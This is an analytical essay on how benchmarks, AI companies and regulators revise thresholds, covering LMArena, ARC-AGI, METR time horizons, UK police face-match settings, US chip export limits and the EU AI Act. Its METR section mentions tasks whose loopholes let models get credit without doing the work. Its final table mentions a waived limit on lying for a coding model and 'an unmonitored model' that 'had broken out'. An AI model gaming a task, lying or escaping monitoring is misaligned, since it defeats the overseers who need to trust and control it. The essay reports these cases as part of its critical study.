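LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Since the start of 2025, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the paper's authors worked, which was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Smaller companies could therefore use the rule, but it still favours whichever developer can build the most variants. Testing before release was also widespread. On its second anniversary, LMArena reported more than 300 such tests, compared with about 400 public models.

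The criticism led to a new rule. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if more than ten variants had been in testing at the same time. In September 2025 it adopted a broader rule, which marks the score of every model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The changelog entry doesn't define "enough", and a company can still test 27 variants and publish one. The rule addresses scores that were high by chance, and a separate requirement that the ranked model be the released one addresses variants tuned to score well on the leaderboard.

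### Scores that new models made look unfair

Arena has kept adjusting how votes count. In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10 percent of votes, and improved the weighting that makes matches between frequently shown models count for less. The weighting change addressed part of the complaint about unequal treatment, because it keeps those models from dominating the calculation, but it didn't give the other developers more data to train on.

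In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from conversations that began with a single chatbot. Since March, it had been turning a tenth of these conversations into matches between two models. It found that the voters in these matches favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the chatbot they had been talking to, and it corrected for both biases. Arena then added the votes it had already collected, which changed the scores. It explained the change and the biases, which makes it less likely that it chose its method to produce particular scores, but outsiders could have judged this better if it had announced in March how it would treat the votes.

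In autumn 2026, Arena changed how it ranks AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Its "steerability" score had measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Under that rule, a model that made 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixed 15 of them would score 75 percent, while a better model that made only two mistakes and fixed one would score 50 percent. On 30 September, Arena began to count every turn it could judge, so that models also earn credit for getting things right the first time.

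Arena acknowledged that the newest leading models needed fewer corrections and that the old score had hidden this advantage, so it knew which models would gain from the change. The correction is still sound, because a model should not score lower for making fewer mistakes. Two weeks later, Arena fixed a similar flaw in its score for using the command line, which had measured only how fast a model recovered from errors. In both cases, it promised to publish earlier scores recalculated under the new method.

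It explained less in July, when it began calculating Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings only from votes collected on or after July 1. That entry names a single model and gives no reason. There may have been a good one, but without it, readers can't tell whether the change fixed a problem or favoured the model.

### Cost and effort in ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of tests designed by the AI researcher François Chollet and run by the ARC Prize foundation. In the first two versions, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. A program with enough computing power can generate and compare many candidate answers, so the foundation considers what a solution costs as well as whether it is correct.

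ARC Prize's public leaderboard already had a $10,000 limit per entry when OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7 percent within the limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize had set 85 percent as the mark for its main prize. Neither run was eligible for that prize, but the extra spending on computing power raised o3's score from below the mark to above it.

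ARC Prize later raised its estimate for the cheaper run from about $20 per puzzle to about $200, basing the new figure on the price of a more expensive OpenAI model. At that price, the 100 puzzles in the test would have cost $20,000, twice the limit. The score stayed on the leaderboard, with its cost listed next to it.

The foundation made cost part of the result in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025. The leaderboard now shows each score against the cost per puzzle, and the main prize required 85 percent at about $0.42 per puzzle. This tightened the standard after o3 had shown that spending more could raise scores, and it fits the purpose of the test. But as computing gets cheaper, the same $0.42 buys more attempts each year, so a dollar limit loosens even if the rule stays the same.

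Epoch AI now lists best scores of 99 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 96 percent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal. ARC Prize counts the actions a model needs to finish a level, divides the human baseline by that number and squares the result. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 40 gets (20/40)² = 25 percent for the level, and one that takes 200 gets 1 percent.

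Squaring makes the test much harsher on inefficient play, lowering the two models' scores from 50 and 10 percent to 25 and 1 percent. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game at launch, while the leading models scored below 1 percent. Readers can't tell from such a score how many levels a model finished, since one that finished them all with ten times as many actions as the baseline would also score only 1 percent. The rule is defensible because Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system learns, but anyone who only wants to know whether a model can finish the games needs a separate measure of completion.

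### One model at 70 and 100 percent

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize verified the result (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*), but the run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent.

A setup is everything around the model during a test, such as the instructions, the tools and the way it keeps track of earlier steps. If Alder had set a safety threshold of 80 percent on this test, Astra would have crossed it in one setup and stayed almost 10 points below it in the other. For Astra, changing the setup had the same effect as lowering the pass mark from 100 percent to about 70. A policy that gives a number but no setup therefore leaves much of the threshold undefined, as the dispute over Google's Deep Think mode also showed.

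The choice of setup can also reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That is almost 9 points above Astra's score on the standard setup, but 21 points below the 100 percent Astra scored on its adapted setup. A fair comparison with that 100 would require testing Claude on a setup built around its own strengths.

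A standard setup lets readers compare models, but it can understate how a model performs in a product its developer has built around it. For a safety test, the higher of the two scores matters more, because an attacker will also look for the setup that works best. It is a problem when a developer can choose after seeing both scores, and advertises the higher one while citing the lower one to argue that a danger is remote. ARC Prize labels the two results, which makes this harder to do unnoticed.

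### How METR's time horizons moved

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours.

To calculate a horizon, METR estimates how long each task takes skilled people. It then runs the model several times on every task and fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent. The result depends on the tasks, the human times and the shape of the curve, so revising any of them also changes the horizons of old models.

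In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and moved the tests to different software. The flawed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model get credit without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, including these:

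| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new estimates were lower for older models and higher for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The estimated horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 54 to 91 times that of the first GPT-4, although neither model had changed. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. METR described this as 20 percent more rapid progress, but a doubling time that is 21 percent shorter makes the rate about 26 percent faster.

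The longer trend since 2019 hardly changed, with a doubling time of 196 days both before and after the change. But METR hadn't retested the earliest models, so it used their old estimates in both calculations.

The new software explains only part of the changes. On the old tasks, it lowered the horizon of Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270 minutes, and the new tasks then raised it to 320. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had updated the pool without rigid selection criteria. This means that part of the apparent acceleration came from choosing different tasks. There is no sign that METR chose them to get a steeper trend, and it published the old and new estimates together, with the data.

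*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of the 228 tasks, may help to explain why the GPT-4 estimates fell so far. It found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI models. If a few more minutes barely make a task harder, a small change in a model's success rate changes its estimated horizon a lot, and the horizons of both versions of GPT-4 are in the 2-to-30-minute range. The finding also means that raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

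The human times are uncertain as well. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of these times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. Counting people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's choice of tasks changed the recent trend more than any of these variations did. A policy that sets a threshold at, say, a 40-hour horizon would need to name the version of the task suite.

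### When models outgrow the tasks

The larger suite had been in use for only a few months when METR's February progress report described it as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate where the curve crosses 50 percent.

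In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. METR said the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but had less effect on earlier ones. This made the newest models look less capable, whereas the January revision had the opposite effect, which is some evidence that METR wasn't adjusting the numbers to support one conclusion.

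On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This was better than continuing to publish precise-looking figures, but it meant the most capable models no longer had a usable time horizon.

METR began to rely on other evidence. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, it mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The wider range of evidence makes up for some of what the saturated suite can't show, but METR controls much less of it, because the company under assessment now supplies most of the scores, whereas METR could previously choose the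 tasks and run them itself.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new set of METR's measurements. The set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers didn't consider any of the results useful, but the newest models reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

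The open-ended tasks test work that a computer can't check, which the old suite left out. They also rely on judgement, because METR's own staff decide whether an evaluation is useful. If the staff's standards change over time, the scores will change too. METR could check for this by having its researchers regrade a few designs from earlier models each year, without telling them which ones are old.

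### A quality target that holds for a whole round

MLPerf, which benchmarks computers rather than AI models, handles such changes in a more orderly way. In its training contest, hardware makers try to train a given model to a fixed level of quality in the shortest time. The organisers publish the quality target before companies submit results, and it applies to everyone in that numbered round.

One task in the MLPerf training benchmark is to train ResNet-50, a model that recognises what is in a photograph. In round 0.5, whose results appeared in December 2018, the model had to identify 74.9 percent of test images correctly. The organisers raised the target to 75.9 percent for round 0.6 in 2019. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson et al., 2020) describes the benchmark and its move to higher targets.

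Here too, the organisers knew the results of round 0.5 when they raised the target. But the change couldn't affect who had won that round, because the old results kept the old target and round number. A company that was slower in round 0.6 could cite the extra percentage point as a reason, and readers could see that the two times measured different things.

Hardware makers help write MLPerf's rules and may well argue for targets that suit their own chips, but they have to do so before the next round, when they don't yet know exactly how their competitors will perform. LMArena had no break between rounds, so when it changed how votes counted, the ranking people were already using changed too.

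Keeping a target fixed is also easier for MLPerf, which measures how fast a computer reaches it. Computers can always get faster, so the benchmark doesn't saturate the way a set of tasks does. METR can't promise to keep its tasks for a year if a model released three months later may solve nearly all of them. It did adopt the most useful part of the practice in January, when it named the revised suite Time Horizon 1.1 and kept the version 1.0 figures beside it. ARC Prize also numbers its tests, but Astra's two scores show that a version number does little to make results comparable unless it also specifies the setup.

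## Regulators and police forces that moved their thresholds

Thresholds set by public authorities can decide who the police investigate, which crashes a carmaker must report and which chips a company may export. In autumn 2024, British police chiefs raised a threshold because a laboratory had found their face-recognition software biased. A month later they reversed the decision because the software was suggesting fewer suspects. The public did not learn of either decision for more than a year.

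### Two ways a face match can go wrong

When police have a picture of a thief from a shop's camera, software can compare the face with every photo in a database and score how alike each pair looks. The face-match threshold is the minimum score a photo needs to go on the list of candidates that an officer sees.

Raising the threshold keeps more strangers off the list but also leaves off more thieves. If the thief's own photo is in the database but scores only 0.78 because the camera caught him from the side, a threshold of 0.80 leaves him off. If the thief has never been arrested and a stranger's photo scores 0.78, a threshold of 0.75 puts the stranger on the list.

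Police across the UK run such searches on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photos taken when people were detained. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. A trained operator looks through the candidates and passes any likely match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it.

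The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test Cognitec's software. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers, including actors, extras and police cadets, among about 180,000 real custody photos. Some searches used a database without a photo of the volunteer, so every candidate above the threshold was a false match.

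| Threshold | True matches found (%) | False matches, everyone (%) | White women (%) | Black men (%) | Black women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 14.9 | 26.8 | 71.6 |

The last four columns show how often a search for someone who wasn't in the database still returned a candidate. At 0.80, this happened in 9.9 percent of searches for Black women and 0.1 percent of searches for white women, a ratio of almost 100 to one. That ratio is imprecise, because the standard error of the figure for white women is as large as the figure itself. It can also mislead, because raising the threshold increases the ratio even as it narrows the gap in percentage points. At 0.70, the ratio is less than five to one, but the software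 returns a wrong person in most searches for Black women.

The people at risk of being misidentified are those whose photos are in the database, and most false candidates belong to the same ethnic group and sex as the person being searched for. So a search for an unknown Black woman mainly puts other Black women with custody photos at risk.

At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it found people in some groups more often than in others. It found 98 percent of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91 percent of the white ones and 87 percent of the Black ones. A missed match can leave a victim's attacker unidentified, but it doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion.

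### Raised in September, lowered in October

The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by a Home Office minister, Jones (2026). The police response became public in December 2025, when Liberty Investigates and the Guardian published an account based on internal documents. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered the threshold raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias.

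After the NPCC raised the threshold in response to the laboratory's results, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them little of use, and the NPCC reversed the increase the following month, even though its own documents acknowledged that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex.

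The strength of the forces' complaint depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. Of every 100 searches, 42 produced candidates under the old threshold but would produce none under the new one. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 lost only 2.4 of every 100 true matches, while false matches fell from 32.6 percent to 0.2 percent. If police searches followed the same pattern, most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong person.

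However, the laboratory used mostly good photos. Blurred images lower the scores of true matches too, so a higher threshold would miss more real suspects in practice than it did in the test. The police could have sampled the 42 and checked how many had led them to the right person, but Wilding and Boffey report no such count. Without one, the drop to 14 percent doesn't show that the tactic had stopped working, because a successful correction would also have reduced the number of leads.

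The best argument for a low threshold is that a person can reject a false candidate but can't recover a true one that the software has hidden. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches where that person was in the database. A careful operator who looked at the top few faces would rarely miss anyone. But the operator has to be careful every time, and the software selects the strangers who look most like the suspect.

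Police inspectors later found that officers didn't always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match from retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the police term for searching with stored pictures. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises their November report, which also found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a false match.

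The laboratory noted that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality. The NPCC could also have kept the higher threshold as the default and let investigators lower it, with a written reason, for a murder or a poor picture. Instead, it restored the lower threshold for all cases, which produced more leads even where they were least valuable.

### What the current threshold seems to be

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says in its summary that the software finds over 99 percent of true matches at the police setting. In the laboratory's table, that rate fits a threshold of around 0.80 or lower and rules out 0.85.

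*Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectors' count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74 percent returned at least one possible match, which is more than five times the share under the higher threshold and more than the share before the episode began. The pictures may have been different, but it is hard to see how the higher threshold could still have been in force.

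At a setting of 0.80, about a tenth of searches for Black women who aren't in the database return a false match, compared with almost three quarters at 0.70. The Home Office said the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", which gives little idea of how often this happens.

The Home Office's *Police*, another written answer, says that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the NPCC, and that the ministry issues no guidance on the setting. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024, the month of the reversal. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, and called this "disappointing" given its regular contact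 with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025. It responded by asking for the inspection and buying new software, while the police reissued their training and guidance. The existing system stayed in use. Wilding and Boffey reported that the Home Office expected the replacement to be in use in 2026, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced in November that forces could start using it in 2027.

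That announcement described the new software as "without bias". A year earlier, the ministry had written more carefully that the police could use the software "at settings with no significant demographic variation". The old software also had a setting with much less bias, but the police stopped using that setting after a month. Whether the new software treats people equally will depend on the threshold someone chooses for it.

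The government also plans a law and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using facial recognition. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable. That question also applies to the threshold, which the police have so far set themselves.

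### A stricter setting for live cameras

London's Metropolitan Police went the other way with its live cameras, which scan passers-by and alert officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. It commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (2023) to study its software, which is made by NEC. The study found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.60 or higher, but more false alerts for Black people at lower settings. The force has since used 0.64. That number can't be compared with the thresholds for the national database, because each company's software scores faces on its own scale.

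The Metropolitan Police had less to gain from a low threshold. A false alert sends officers to stop somebody in public, while a false candidate in a database search wastes a few minutes of an operator's time. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, is suing the force after its live cameras wrongly identified him and officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

The government publishes the settings for some live facial recognition cameras. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, a table of operations at the port of Holyhead, lists a threshold of 0.64 beside the numbers of faces and alerts. This makes the secrecy about the national database's settings harder to defend. Knowing the threshold also wouldn't help a suspect lower his face's score from 0.82 to 0.78.

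The stricter setting isn't a national rule. PoliticsHome reported that Essex and Suffolk Police use a different company's software at 0.55, and that Suffolk's policy allows a lower setting if an officer can justify it, for instance immediately after a terrorist attack. This exception is easier to defend than the 2024 reversal because Suffolk wrote down the exception and its purpose beforehand. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that Essex paused its cameras after a study found potential bias, then revised its procedures and said it was ready to resume. In February 2026 Jones confirmed that the Home Office had set no limit on the share of people that live cameras may misidentify.

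### Crashes that carmakers no longer have to report

Some legal thresholds determine when a company must report to the authorities. Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that occur while an automated system is driving or shortly after it switches off. Its order covers driverless vehicles, such as Waymo's taxis, and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a person supervises.

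An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 loosened the order in three ways. Companies no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because a vehicle was towed away. They still have to report it if someone dies or needs hospital treatment, if an airbag inflates, or if the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies used to report even a scratch involving a driverless vehicle, but now they have to report minor crashes only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The deadline for reporting serious crashes went from one day to five.

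If a car on Autopilot hit a barrier and broke a wheel, but no airbag inflated and nobody was hurt, Tesla had to report the crash if it happened on 15 June but not if it happened on 17 June.

NHTSA said it wanted to focus on critical safety information and remove unnecessary and duplicate reporting. This reasoning has some merit. Whether a car was towed is a poor measure of danger, since a harmless collision can disable a car, and an agency that receives fewer trivial reports can spend more time on serious ones. The longer deadline may also produce more accurate reports.

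Critics objected that the change could benefit Tesla most, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, was then one of President Trump's closest advisers. Reuters had reported in December 2024 that Trump's transition team wanted to scrap the reporting requirement, which Tesla disliked. By Reuters' count, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in the data up to mid-October 2024. Tesla's complaint about such comparisons was fair, because its cars send it crash data automatically, while some competitors may never learn that a system was on. But that is a reason to adjust the comparison or require better data from the others.

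The amendment kept the reports on deaths, so investigators still see Tesla's worst crashes, but they lose early warnings. A system that tends to misread a certain kind of barrier will probably damage many cars before it kills someone, and investigators can find the pattern sooner if they see the minor crashes.

NHTSA changed its crash-reporting order after four years of results, and nobody has identified one result that prompted the change. It announced the amendment in April 2025, about seven weeks before it took effect. The old reports record injuries, airbag deployments and towing, so anyone can recount them under the new criteria and compare the years fairly. Recounting the newer crashes under the old criteria is impossible because the data omit crashes that companies no longer report. A drop in reports after June 2025 therefore doesn't show that the systems became safer.

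### Chips built to fall below a limit

A company can also change its product to suit a threshold, and the authority may then move the threshold. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the chips used to train advanced AI. A chip needed a licence if its performance score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

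Nvidia's A100 was over both limits. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculates just as fast but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second. It then did the same with its next chip. The H800 scored almost 16,000, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it without a licence because its connections were slow enough.

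The second condition mattered because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. But engineers can partly work around slow connections, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The Commerce Department closed the gap in October 2023, in direct response to what Nvidia had done. It dropped the condition on data exchange, so a performance score of 4,800 was enough on its own to bring a chip under the rule. It also limited performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip, so that companies couldn't get round the rule by selling many small chips. The department published its reasons with the new rule.

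Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit for less dense chips. Its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with that score is restricted. The rule set no limit on how fast a chip reads its own memory, and the H20 did this faster than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip when the 2023 rule came out. Fast memory matters most when a finished model is answering questions, and this use became more important as developers built models that reason at length.

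Nvidia did nothing illegal, and a company can hardly be blamed for reading the limits it has to obey. The government wanted to restrict China's ability to build advanced AI, but the limits covered only some of what that takes, and each new chip revealed another omission. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that she would restrict any chip redesigned to get around the limits as soon as it appeared, which would have made the published limits little more than provisional.

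In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. It did so by letter instead of a published rule, so investors and the public first heard of it from Nvidia's securities filing. After lobbying against the restriction, Nvidia announced in July that the government would grant the licences. In August, although the H20's specifications had not changed since April, the administration agreed to grant them in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

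A much larger change followed in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the government. The H200's performance score is nearly 16,000, more than six times the H20's. In January 2026, the Commerce Department turned the announcement into a rule. Chips above the 2023 limits still needed a licence, but the department would consider applications case by case, instead of refusing them by default, if the chip's performance score was below 21,000 and its memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's existing competitor to the H200, the MI325X, has a score of about 20,900, just below the new limit. Unlike in 2022, Nvidia did not have to design a new chip to fit below the limit.

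Supporters of the sales argue that China will build its own chips faster if it can't buy American ones, and that the United States gains some influence when Chinese developers depend on Nvidia's software. Opponents reply that China's main shortage is computing power and that Chinese firms will develop their own chips anyway. Both arguments are about strategy, and neither depends on the H200 being less capable than the government used to think. Taking a share of the revenue is harder to explain on security grounds, because a fee doesn't make a dangerous chip safer to export.

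### A European threshold that has stayed put

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole European market, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. More and more models cross this threshold, and their developers must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

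A common way to estimate the number of operations used to train a model is to multiply its number of parameters (adjustable values) by the number of text fragments in its training data, then by six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion fragments. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold of 10^25.

When the EU's negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, only a few models were above it, including OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. That is too many if lawmakers wanted to single out a handful of the most powerful models. The threshold may also miss some models at least as capable as GPT-4, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, and this is a problem if lawmakers wanted to cover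 all such models.

Under the Act, the European Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. The Commission must change the threshold when that is needed to keep up with the state of the art, which the Act says better algorithms or more efficient hardware may require. The Act doesn't list the cost to developers as a ground for changing it.

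By early 2026 the Commission had not used this power to revise the threshold, although many models had passed it. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers a larger share of new models each year. A developer whose typical model has grown from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 operations now faces stricter requirements under the same law.

The Act allows case-by-case decisions, which makes an imperfect threshold more tolerable. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks the capabilities the law is meant to address, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. Unlike Nvidia with the A800, a developer that trains a very capable model with 9 × 10^24 operations can't be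 sure that staying below the threshold will exempt it.

The United States also had a similar threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The EU can't drop its threshold that quickly, because any new number has to appear in a published act, which the European Parliament and member governments have time to stop. British police chiefs could undo their new threshold within a month without telling the public.

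## What drove the revisions and how to tell a correction from a convenient change

The table lists fourteen of the main cases in the order the rules changed. Where a company reinterpreted a rule, the change date is the day it announced its interpretation.

| Case | Rule | Result | Change | Who decided | Direction | Stated reason | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export limits | Oct 2022 | Late 2022 | Oct 2023 | US Commerce Department | Tightened | Nvidia had built a chip to fit below the limit | US export control, at Nvidia's expense |
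| SWE-bench cut to 500 tasks | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 | OpenAI and the benchmark's creators | Scores rose | Unfair tests, unclear tasks | All developers |
| Police face-search threshold lowered again | Sept 2024 | Autumn 2024 | Oct 2024 | UK police chiefs | Loosened | Too few leads | Police forces |
| Chatbot ranking limited to released models | Before April 2025 | April 2025 | April 2025 | LMArena | Tightened | Meta had misread the policy | Users and Meta's rivals |
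| Persuasion no longer rated | Dec 2023 | From Aug 2024 | April 2025 | OpenAI | Loosened | Not a severe harm as defined | OpenAI |
| Insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | By March 2025 | Not public | May 2025 | Anthropic | Loosened | Theft by insiders adds little risk | Anthropic |
| Limit on lying waived for a coding model | 20 Aug 2025 | 26 Aug 2025 | 26 Aug 2025 | xAI | Loosened | Few would use it as a general assistant | xAI |
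| New hacking threshold and tests | Feb 2025 | 2025 | Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind | Mixed | Old tests nearly outgrown | Unclear |
| Misalignment safeguards only for autonomous models | April 2025 | Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Loosened | Ambiguous wording | OpenAI |
| Warning line for virus protocols | Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Loosened | Closer to real obstacles | Anthropic, slightly |
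| Pause promise and entry-level research threshold dropped | Sept 2023 and March 2025 | Nov 2025 to Feb 2026 | Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Loosened | Rivals would carry on | Anthropic |
| Humanity's Last Exam corrected | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 | Alibaba's team | Scores rose | Wrong answers | All developers |
| Research threshold reworded | April 2026 | Exact date not public | July 2026 | Anthropic | Loosened or clarified | Steady progress isn't runaway progress | Anthropic, until November |
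| Monitoring extended to less capable models | April 2025 | July 2026 | Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Tightened | An unmonitored model had broken out | The public, at OpenAI's expense |

In all seven clear loosenings, whoever made the change gained from it. This is only weak evidence that the gain was the motive, because a company that relaxes its own rule always saves itself some trouble, whether or not the rule was sensible. These cases also don't show that loosenings are more common than tightenings, since journalists and watchdog groups look for loosenings.

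### Motive and opportunity

Faulty measurement almost entirely explains the two benchmark corrections. Fixing the unfair tests and wrong answers helped competitors as much as the people who made the fixes. Saturation explains less, because it gave Google a good reason to prepare harder hacking challenges but not to redefine the threshold as well.

Ambiguous wording alone rarely causes a revision. OpenAI's framework had contained the disputed sentence about misalignment safeguards for ten months before the company called it ambiguous. By then a model had reached the level at which following the stricter reading would be a burden. That gave OpenAI a motive to look closely at the sentence, and the loose drafting allowed it to choose between readings.

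Cost can be a good reason to change a rule, since money spent on a protection that prevents very little is better spent elsewhere. But people can usually count what they lose because of a protection, while its benefit is often harm that didn't happen. British police forces knew how many leads they had lost under the higher face-search threshold, but nobody had a list of the people officers would otherwise have questioned by mistake.

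When the people being measured game a rule, the authority usually tightens it. Nvidia designed a chip just below the Commerce Department's limit, and Meta submitted to LMArena a chatbot it had tuned to please voters. The Commerce Department and LMArena changed their rules in response. Those changes could still be bad, but they look less suspicious than a company's revision of its own policy because neither body was excusing its own results.

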